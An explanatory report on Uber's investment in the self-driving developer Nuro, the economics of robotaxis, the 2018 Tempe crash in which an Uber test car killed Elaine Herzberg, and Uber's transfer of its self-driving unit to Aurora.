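# Uber's investment in Nuro and its exit from building self-driving cars

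## Uber, Nuro and how a robotaxi business works

Reuters reported on June 3, 2026 that Uber had committed close to $500 million to Nuro, a developer of self-driving software. *Uber's commitment to self-driving startup Nuro is close to $500 million*, by Abhirup Roy, cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and both companies declined to comment. Until then, Uber had described a "multi-hundred-million" dollar investment, which could mean $200 million or $900 million. The Next Web's *Uber's bet on Nuro is bigger than it let on* (2026), published a day later, focused on the difference between that description and the reported figure.

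The report also drew notice because of Uber's history with self-driving cars. Uber once had its own engineers working on them in its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and in March 2018 one of the group's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Eight years later, Uber was paying outsiders to develop the same kind of system.

After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads in March 2018 and resumed that December. It gave up building the system only in December 2020, when it agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, a developer of automated driving systems that now works mainly on freight trucks. That agreement came two years and nine months after the crash, so other causes may have contributed. Press accounts tend to compress this history. Carscoops, a car news site, wrote in June 2026 that the crash "pushed Uber out of the self-driving business", and Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless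 Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, put the end of the program "nearly 10 years ago".

Roy's $500 million figure is the total Uber has committed to Nuro. It combines investments made since 2025 with further sums due only when Nuro reaches agreed targets. Carscoops described the $500 million as money Uber had reportedly invested, though it also explained that the money came in stages. Reuters disclosed the total on June 3, 2026, which is not the date of a payment.

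Two former Google engineers founded Nuro in 2016 to build small delivery vehicles. In 2024, the company turned to licensing its self-driving system, the Nuro Driver, to carmakers and ride services. Uber and Nuro's planned robotaxi service will use a version of the Gravity SUV, supplied by Lucid, a California maker of luxury electric cars. Their main competitor in the San Francisco Bay Area will be Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo operates roughly 4,000 vehicles in more than a dozen metropolitan areas, according to Maxwell.

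### What an automated driving system does

An automated driving system is the sensors, computer and software that steer, brake and accelerate a car in place of a human driver. Engineers usually divide its work into five steps (sense, classify, predict, plan, act), which the system repeats many times a second.

The Gravity test cars sense their surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. Cameras detect color and shape, so they can read a traffic light. Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so if an echo returns after 200 nanoseconds, the light has traveled 60 meters there and back, and the object is 30 meters away. Radar does the same with radio waves and works better in rain and fog. It also measures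 an object's speed from the shift in the echo's frequency.

Suppose the object 30 meters ahead is a person who has just stepped off the curb, and the car is traveling at 30 miles an hour, or a little over 13 meters a second. The software has to classify the cluster of points and pixels as a pedestrian because, unlike a signpost, a pedestrian will probably keep moving. Next it predicts the person's path. At an ordinary walking pace, the person will be about three meters into the road, in front of the car, when it arrives a little over two seconds later. The system then plans a full stop and sends commands to the brakes. Hard braking from that speed takes about 13 meters, so the system has about 17 meters, or 1.3 seconds, to get from the first echo to the brake command.

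An error early in this chain carries through to the later steps. If the software mistakes the pedestrian for a fixed object, it predicts no movement and plans no stop, so the car doesn't brake, even though each later step worked as designed. Many developers now train a single neural network to do several of the steps together. This makes the steps less distinct, but the car still has to work out what is in front of it and where that thing is going.

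The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of the driving the system can do. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4, no human needs to take over, but the system works only in set places and conditions, and the car must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Level 5 would work anywhere a person could drive. The area where a Level 4 car operates can be quite small. When Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced the start of driverless testing in November 2026, the initial area covered Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, Maxwell reported.

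A level describes what a system is designed to do and is a poor measure of how well it does it. Nuro describes its technology as Level 4, yet for most of a year every Gravity test car running on the Nuro Driver had a safety operator on board. A safety operator, or "safety driver" as much of the press calls it, is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat, watches the test car and takes over when needed. The better the system drives, the less the operator has to do and the harder it becomes to stay alert.

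People have had a smaller role in the Gravity test program as it has advanced. In October 2025 they were still driving the cars manually, a Nuro spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Nuro dates the first autonomous tests on public roads, with safety operators, to December 2025. Chowdhry (2026) gives the same month in *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing*, but Kothari writes in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the cars have been on the road since January. In April 2026 selected Uber employees began ordering rides through the app, still with a safety operator as backup, according to TechCrunch's *Uber and Nuro begin testing premium robotaxi service in San Francisco*. Driverless testing, on public roads with no safety operator in the car, followed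 in November.

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while an automated driving system drives it. The Gravity cars do not meet this definition yet. Kothari reports that the partners expect to open paid rides to the public in the first quarter of 2027.

### How Uber earns money from a ride

According to Uber's guide for drivers, the money a rider pays through the app goes to the driver, commercial auto insurance that US states require, government charges such as tolls and airport fees, and Uber. The driver, whom Uber treats as an independent provider, supplies the car and pays for fuel, repairs and depreciation. Investors call such a business asset-light because it sells a service without owning the vehicles that provide it.

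Estimates of Uber's share of fares vary. Uber says it kept 21% of each fare on average in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers. The newsletter also reports a study by Len Sherman, who found that the gap between what riders pay and what drivers earn began to widen in 2019 and grew sharply after 2022, when Uber started setting the fare and payout separately for each trip. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), a report from a workers' advocacy group, reproduces driver pay statements that show 45% going to the driver, 17% to Uber and 38% to neither. Uber attributes the remainder to taxes and operating expenses. NELP objects that drivers also have taxes and expenses, which are not subtracted before their share is calculated.

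The two pay statements illustrate the dispute over how to count Uber's share of a fare, though they cannot establish an average. Insurance alone takes 21% of a typical fare, according to a study by the analytics firm Gridwise that The Drive reported. Counting that money as Uber's, rather than as a cost it passes on, raises the company's apparent share by about a fifth of the fare.

Uber's accounts are more reliable for the totals. The company's preferred measure is gross bookings, which Transport Topics' *Uber Misses Estimates Even as Rideshare, Delivery Trips Soar* defines as the value of rides and delivery orders, including what drivers and merchants earn but excluding tips. In the second quarter of 2026, rides produced $28.99 billion of gross bookings and $7.36 billion of revenue for Uber, according to figures published by the brokerage Webull, or about 25 cents of revenue per dollar of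 bookings. It would have been about 29 cents without a change in the United Kingdom that doesn't affect the underlying economics. Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) says the company now subtracts driver pay from revenue there instead of listing it as a cost.

Uber pays for insurance, staff and other expenses out of its revenue. It reported an operating margin of 7.6% of gross bookings for its rides business, before some company-wide costs. At these averages, Uber receives about $5 in revenue from a $20 ride, of which about $1.50 is operating profit. Most of the other $15 goes to the driver.

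Across all of Uber's services, 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned more than $25 billion in that quarter, while Uber's own operating income was $1.9 billion. The size of those earnings makes driverless cars attractive to Uber. If it could save a tenth of what it pays drivers and couriers and keep all of it, its operating income would more than double. Competition would probably force Uber to pass much of the saving on to riders, but lower fares would bring more rides.

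The driver's pay does not all become profit, however, because the driver also supplied the car. Someone has to buy the robotaxi and its sensors, charge it, clean it, insure it and park it. Demand for rides also varies through the day, and while Uber pays nothing for a human driver who is off work, an idle robotaxi keeps losing value. Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi costs $100,000 and lasts five years. That is about $55 a day, or $2.20 a ride if the car completes 25 rides and $5.50 if it completes ten. The number of rides each car completes therefore matters much more to a robotaxi fleet than to a business whose drivers supply their own cars.

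The same change threatens Uber. In a market with human drivers, a newcomer has to attract riders and drivers at the same time, because riders choose the app with cars nearby and drivers choose the app with riders waiting. Uber's size protects it here. It had 215 million monthly users and 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). A company with its own robotaxis does not need to recruit drivers. It can put a few hundred cars into a city and offer them through its own app, so it only has to attract riders.

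Uber warns shareholders of this danger in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that US regulators require. It names Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as current or potential competitors, and says that driverless cars could let rivals charge substantially lower prices and that partners could remove their vehicles from its app. The warning alone would prove little, because companies list even remote risks in such filings. But Waymo already runs its own app alongside the cars it offers through Uber, and Maxwell reports that Waymo plans to end the arrangement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta. In August 2026, Transport Topics reported that some investors doubted Uber's future for this reason.

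Uber argued in its August remarks that developers need more than a good automated driver. They also need fleets, charging, insurance, financing and a steady stream of passengers. Uber expects even developers with their own apps to connect cars to its network to keep the cars busy. The argument is strongest for a developer like Nuro, which makes its money from licensing and has no large ride service of its own.

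### Timeline

- **2015:** Uber starts its own self-driving program in Pittsburgh.
- **March 2018:** An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, and Uber halts testing.
- **December 2018:** Uber resumes testing on public roads.
- **December 2020:** Uber agrees to sell ATG to Aurora.
- **2024:** Nuro turns to licensing its system.
- **July 2025:** Uber, Lucid and Nuro announce their partnership.
- **December 2025:** Nuro begins autonomous road tests of the Lucid Gravity with safety operators.
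- **April 2026:** Uber employees begin test rides in the Bay Area.
- **June 3, 2026:** Reuters reports that Uber's commitments to Nuro total nearly $500 million.
- **November 24, 2026:** Uber, Lucid and Nuro announce driverless testing in the Bay Area.

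## How Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an ATG test car struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was traveling at 39 miles an hour under the control of an automated driving system, with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Newsday (2023) describes Herzberg's death as the first to involve an autonomous test vehicle, though people had died earlier in cars with some self-driving features, including a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016.

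The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, took 20 months to complete its inquiry. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's sensor data, video from inside and outside the car, and Vasquez's phone records.

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that ATG's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. The road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the median, where signs prohibited crossing and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet north. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

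### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away.

ATG's software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if unknown, "other." For most labels, the software assumed a goal, such as a vehicle in a traffic lane continuing along that lane. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, or tracking history. Objects labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

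The NTSB reconstructed this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and traveling along the left lane |
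| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; delay ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

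According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed, so it treated Herzberg as a new object with no past movement. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, the goal attached to that label was wrong. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so the software predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car, when she was walking across it.

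Her actual path was fairly simple. When the car first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median. The NTSB's lane widths imply that she then walked roughly 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or a little over five feet a second. Software that had kept her earlier positions and projected her path from them would have placed her in front of the car, however it classified her.

The software never labeled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, though it also says the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software didn't assign those pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only if the "pedestrian" label persisted, so an intermittent correct label would have had the same problem as the wrong ones.

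At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass Herzberg on the right. She was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the car no longer had room to pass. The software did not register an emergency until then. The car had slowed slightly by this time, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection.

ATG had designed an emergency procedure called action suppression. If avoiding a crash required unusually hard or sudden braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. ATG told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there.

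After the delay, the software would brake as hard as it was permitted to if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to lessen the impact, although the car could still have done so, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* points out. Vasquez heard the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterward.

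### When the car could still have stopped

The NTSB's figures can be used to estimate the last moment when braking would have saved Herzberg. The estimate below is not an NTSB finding.

Tempe police determined that the Volvo could brake on that stretch of road at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, losing 29.6 feet per second, or about 20 mph, of speed each second. A car's stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate. At 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, that is 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6), or about 70 feet. A car at a steady 44 mph covers that distance in 1.1 seconds, so to stop in time, the Volvo had to begin full braking at least 1.1 seconds before impact.

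ATG's software could not brake that hard. Its braking was limited to 0.71 g, and its jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, to 5 meters per second cubed. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking.

| Braking from 44 mph (calculated) | Stopping distance | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at 0.92 g | 70 feet | 1.1 seconds |
| ATG's limit of 0.71 g, reached at once | 91 feet | 1.4 seconds |
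| ATG's limit of 0.71 g, reached gradually within the jerk limit | 134 feet | 2.1 seconds |

The software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking at that point could in principle just have stopped the car in time, but this was doubtful in practice because brakes take a moment to reach full force. Under its own braking limits, the software needed to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact, when it was still predicting that a bicycle would travel up the next lane.

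Removing the one-second delay, which has drawn much of the criticism, would not have prevented the crash on its own. If the software had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact and stayed within its limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph, as estimated by the same method. Most of the available time had already passed because the software failed to predict her path.

A human driver also needs time to react. Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 97 feet and moves the deadline for noticing Herzberg to about 2.6 seconds before impact. The car came out of a curve onto a straight stretch 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away and Herzberg was just entering the left through lane. A driver who noticed her then would have had about 1.3 seconds to spare.

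The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, but it set an earlier deadline for braking, about two seconds before impact. That matches the 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop averages half its initial speed, so in 2.1 seconds it covers the distance an unbraked car would cover in about one second. The NTSB's deadline therefore appears to be about a second too early. An attentive driver would then have had more time to brake, which strengthens the NTSB's conclusion.

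ATG later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and brake without the delay. ATG then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. It reported that this version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before. The test suggests that the sensors had collected enough information for the software to avoid the crash. But it is weak evidence of how the new software would have handled other unexpected situations, because ATG ran the test itself on a crash its engineers had already studied.

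### The safeguards outside the software

The NTSB criticized ATG for removing or neglecting the protections that should have kept a software mistake from killing someone. It did not expect software still under development to be free of mistakes.

The Volvo XC90 came with a system called City Safety, which warns the driver of a pedestrian ahead and brakes if the driver does nothing. ATG set up its test cars so that City Safety switched off whenever ATG's own system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

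Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's speed was also right at the system's 43 mph limit for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

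The technical conflict was real, but ATG could have solved it. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a system safety mailing list, suggests the obvious solution, which was to use different radar frequencies. After the crash, ATG changed the frequencies and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems. City Safety stayed on when testing resumed in December 2018.

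With City Safety off, the car depended on its operator. Until the fall of 2017, ATG put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other, in the passenger seat, noted the system's errors on a laptop. ATG then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made note-taking quicker. ATG told investigators that using one person per car let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The change gave the operator more to do and, in the NTSB's view, removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention.

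Vasquez was alone in the car. Her phone account streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving. During the previous lap, one glance lasted 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before impact.

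Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for the difficulty of staying alert while a machine works well. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode.

ATG banned phone use behind the wheel and could have checked for it, because each car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. ATG dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, and ATG had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

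No one at ATG was responsible for considering these risks together. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also covered that role. ATG used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators said they met such pedestrians routinely, but ATG's software had no provision for them.

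### The NTSB's findings and recommendations

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture."

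The NTSB also listed Herzberg's own actions among the factors that contributed to the crash. She crossed outside a crosswalk, in front of an approaching car, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated that she was impaired. The NTSB could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down.

The remaining contributing factor was insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. When ATG began testing there, an executive order let companies run automated cars without applying for permission. An order of March 1, 2018 required a written statement from companies testing with nobody in the car, but no similar statement from those with an operator on board, so ATG filed nothing. The governor suspended ATG's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 any other developer could still test in Arizona the way ATG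 had. California required a permit, trained operators and prior testing under controlled conditions.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, had no standard for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted assessments, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator.

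The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to make the assessments mandatory and to evaluate them, including the plans for keeping operators attentive. It asked Arizona to require every developer to submit an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to urge other states to do the same.

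The NTSB recommended that ATG finish building a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. ATG had already started and expected the work to take until 2024. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed the recommendation on April 26, 2024, by which time ATG belonged to another developer.

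### The settlement and the criminal cases

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) observed that the settlement spared Uber a trial that might have set a precedent on who is liable when an autonomous car kills someone.

The criminal case moved more slowly. The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). To avoid a conflict of interest, it passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons.

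Polk returned the case to Maricopa County without clearing Vasquez. She advised the police to have an expert analyze the video of the collision, which she thought probably misrepresented what happened. The video makes the road look very dark, and Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much farther. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph spotted a colleague in dark clothing, standing with a bicycle, from 637 feet away. Visibility mattered to the case against Vasquez because she had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere." Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reported that police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable."

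Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Under the plea, the conviction could be reduced to a misdemeanor if she completed her probation, Newsday reported.

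She was not watching the road, but the plea did not settle what she was looking at. Her lawyers said that the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. If so, the distraction came partly from her job. But she told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the car's tablet. The tablet's records show no interaction at that time. The camera inside the car did not capture the phone while she was driving, however, so the NTSB inferred what she was watching from the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

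### The dispute over blame

Vasquez is the only person a court has punished for Herzberg's death. The argument for punishing only her is that she could have done much to help prevent it with little effort. She had about four seconds of clear road to see Herzberg, and her employer had told her not to use a phone. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only," which was to keep her eyes on the road.

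Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, replied that such a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had left her in the car without a second employee. In *Death By Uber 4*, an essay on the website Visual Expert, Green argues that dozens of uneventful trips over the same route inevitably wear down a person's vigilance. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognized this and still named the operator as the probable cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the operator's mind. Streetsblog's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) interpreted the decision not to charge Uber as a signal that technology companies could take extreme risks on public roads without punishment.

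Green's argument is persuasive about drifting attention, but it explains less well why someone would stream a television show for an entire shift on the road. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction. Other operators worked under the same conditions, and there is no evidence that most of them streamed shows. But the 18 violations that ATG had already found are strong evidence against Uber. ATG found them through infrequent checks, so the true number was probably higher. It was also still catching violations after it had removed the second person from the car, so it could not reasonably treat an inattentive operator as a remote possibility.

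Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, put some responsibility on everyone involved. In a statement attached to the report, he refused to call the crash an accident, because accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was "predictable and avoidable." He criticized Vasquez for using her phone, ATG for failing to check its cameras, and NHTSA for leaving safety to voluntary guidance. He also held Herzberg partly responsible, while acknowledging that some would see this as blaming the victim.

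Part of the disagreement comes from treating judgments made for different purposes as if they were the same. The NTSB looks for causes to prevent future crashes. Its rules exclude assigning blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, which is harder when the failure is spread across an organization than when a camera has recorded one person looking down. Polk may have had sound legal grounds for not charging Uber. Because she never explained them and the civil settlement came so early, no court publicly examined whether ATG's decisions about braking, staffing and supervision were negligent.

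## From the pause in testing to the sale of Uber's self-driving unit

Uber's self-driving program ran from early 2015 to January 2021, and the Tempe crash came about halfway through.

### Why Uber started and how it built a team

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive until June 2017, once called autonomous vehicles "existential" to the company's survival, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). He had explained his reasoning at a 2014 conference, saying that riders were paying for "the other dude in the car" as well as the car. A company that removed the driver first could undercut Uber on every trip, and Google had been working on a self-driving car since 2009.

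Uber had almost no robotics engineers, so it recruited them from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In February 2015 it announced a research partnership with the university, and within months it had hired about 40 people from the National Robotics Engineering Center there, including the director. The partnership produced little, but the new employees became the core of the unit later called ATG.

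In August 2016 Uber bought Otto, a startup about seven months old that was fitting automated driving systems to freight trucks. The press reported a price of $680 million, or 1% of Uber's value at the time, although much of that depended on Otto meeting future targets. Its co-founder Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, took charge of all Uber's self-driving work. A month later, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars to selected customers in Pittsburgh, with employees in the front seats.

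Uber next launched its self-driving cars in San Francisco, in December 2016, without a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. Holders had to report crashes and publish how often a human took over from the software. Uber argued that the rules covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, which its cars could not do. The DMV replied that a car with self-driving equipment needed a permit however closely a person monitored it. About a week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars.

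Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor had publicly invited the company. It got a California permit the following March. That month, one of its Volvos flipped over in a collision in Tempe, Maxwell notes, and Uber suspended testing for a few days. Police blamed the other driver.

Uber's argument in California depended on the person in the driver's seat paying constant attention. Less than a year later, ATG cut its test crews from two people to one.

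### The Waymo trade-secrets suit

In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber in federal court in San Francisco. It alleged that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files shortly before he left Google in January 2016, and that Uber had bought Otto to get the technology. Waymo became suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email with a drawing of an Uber lidar circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's design.

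Levandowski invoked his right not to incriminate himself and refused to hand over documents. Uber fired him in May 2017, nine months after buying his company. Judge William Alsup barred him from Uber's lidar work and, unusually, referred the matter to federal prosecutors.

The trial opened on February 5, 2018, and the two companies settled on the fifth day. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million at a $72 billion valuation, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, expressed regret but denied that any trade secrets had reached Uber. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he served any of it.

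Uber's settlement with Waymo provided for an independent expert to examine Uber's software. In November 2019, Uber disclosed that the expert had found problems with some functions. Uber warned shareholders that it might have to redesign them or pay Waymo for a license.

### Testing after the crash

The crash came five weeks after the settlement. Uber stopped testing in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, and let its California permit lapse at the end of March 2018. In May it permanently closed the Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people, most of them safety operators. In July it shut down the truck program it had acquired with Otto.

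Besides changing the software and the Volvo's own braking system, ATG rebuilt its operator program before it returned to the road. It laid off about 100 operators in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and created 55 more technical positions that they could apply for. It put two people back in each car, shortened their time at the wheel and installed equipment that monitored the driver's attention during the trip. From July, employees drove the cars manually in Pittsburgh.

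Pennsylvania's transportation department authorized Uber to resume automated driving, and the cars returned to Pittsburgh's streets on December 20, 2018. ATG limited them to 25 mph on a loop of about a mile between two of its offices, on weekdays, in daylight and in dry weather. A car at 25 mph can stop in about a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph, the Volvo's approximate speed before it hit Herzberg. The limits excluded both the speed and the darkness of the Tempe crash, but they also meant that ATG was collecting data on only a tiny part of the driving a robotaxi would have to do.

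In April 2019, 13 months after the crash, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso together invested $667 million in ATG, and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020), the deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, including the new $1 billion. The three investors thus received about 14% of ATG, and Uber kept most of the rest.

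That valuation calls for caution because the investors were not independent of Uber. SoftBank was already its largest shareholder, and Toyota had invested $500 million in it the year before. Uber was also weeks away from selling its shares to the public, and a high valuation for ATG helped its case to prospective shareholders. But the investors did put in $1 billion, and they knew about the crash when they did.

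### What the unit cost

Uber's April 2019 filing for its stock market listing disclosed the program's costs, and Carrier Management (2019) took the first three figures below from that filing. The last two come from Uber's later results and show the unit's adjusted loss instead, which excludes items such as stock-based pay.

| Period | Cost (millions) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $230 | Research and development expense |
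| 2017 | $384 | Research and development expense |
| 2018 | $457 | Research and development expense |
| 2019 | $499 | Adjusted loss |
| January to September 2020 | $303 | Adjusted loss |

All five figures include other projects, such as Uber's flying taxis, so they somewhat overstate ATG's costs. Even so, they show that pausing testing saved little money. Spending rose 19% in 2018, although ATG's cars did no automated driving on public roads for nine months of that year. Most of the money evidently went on engineers and equipment, which Uber had to pay for whether or not the cars were on the road.

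In 2018 these projects took $457 million, almost a third, of Uber's $1.5 billion research and development budget, according to MediaPost's *Uber files for IPO, hedges bets on driverless cars*. In its IPO filing, Uber predicted "a long period of hybrid autonomy," in which driverless cars would gradually take over particular uses while human drivers served most customers. ATG had built more than 250 self-driving vehicles by then.

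### What Uber gave Aurora and what it received

On December 7, 2020, Uber agreed to transfer ATG to Aurora, a startup led by Chris Urmson, who had previously run Google's self-driving project. Uber received no cash, although most headlines called the deal a sale. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), Aurora would acquire ATG through a series of mergers, and Uber would invest $400 million in Aurora at the closing. In return, Uber would own about 26% of Aurora. Uber, ATG's outside investors and the employees who moved to Aurora would together own about 40%.

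*Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reported that Khosrowshahi and a second Uber representative would join Aurora's board. The companies agreed to work together to launch self-driving cars on Uber's network. *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020) reported that ATG's 1,200 employees would join Aurora's 600, but that ATG's chief executive, Eric Meyhofer, would not. The deal closed in January 2021.

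The deal valued the combined company at $10 billion, so Uber's $400 million would have bought only about 4% of it. Uber received the rest of its 26% stake as payment for ATG, though some reports gave the impression that the cash bought the whole stake. Tech Brew's *Uber divests future tech bets* (2020) valued ATG at about $4 billion, 45% less than in 2019. That figure is the ATG side's 40% share of the $10 billion, which includes Uber's cash. Without the cash, ATG accounted for about $3.6 billion, half its 2019 valuation.

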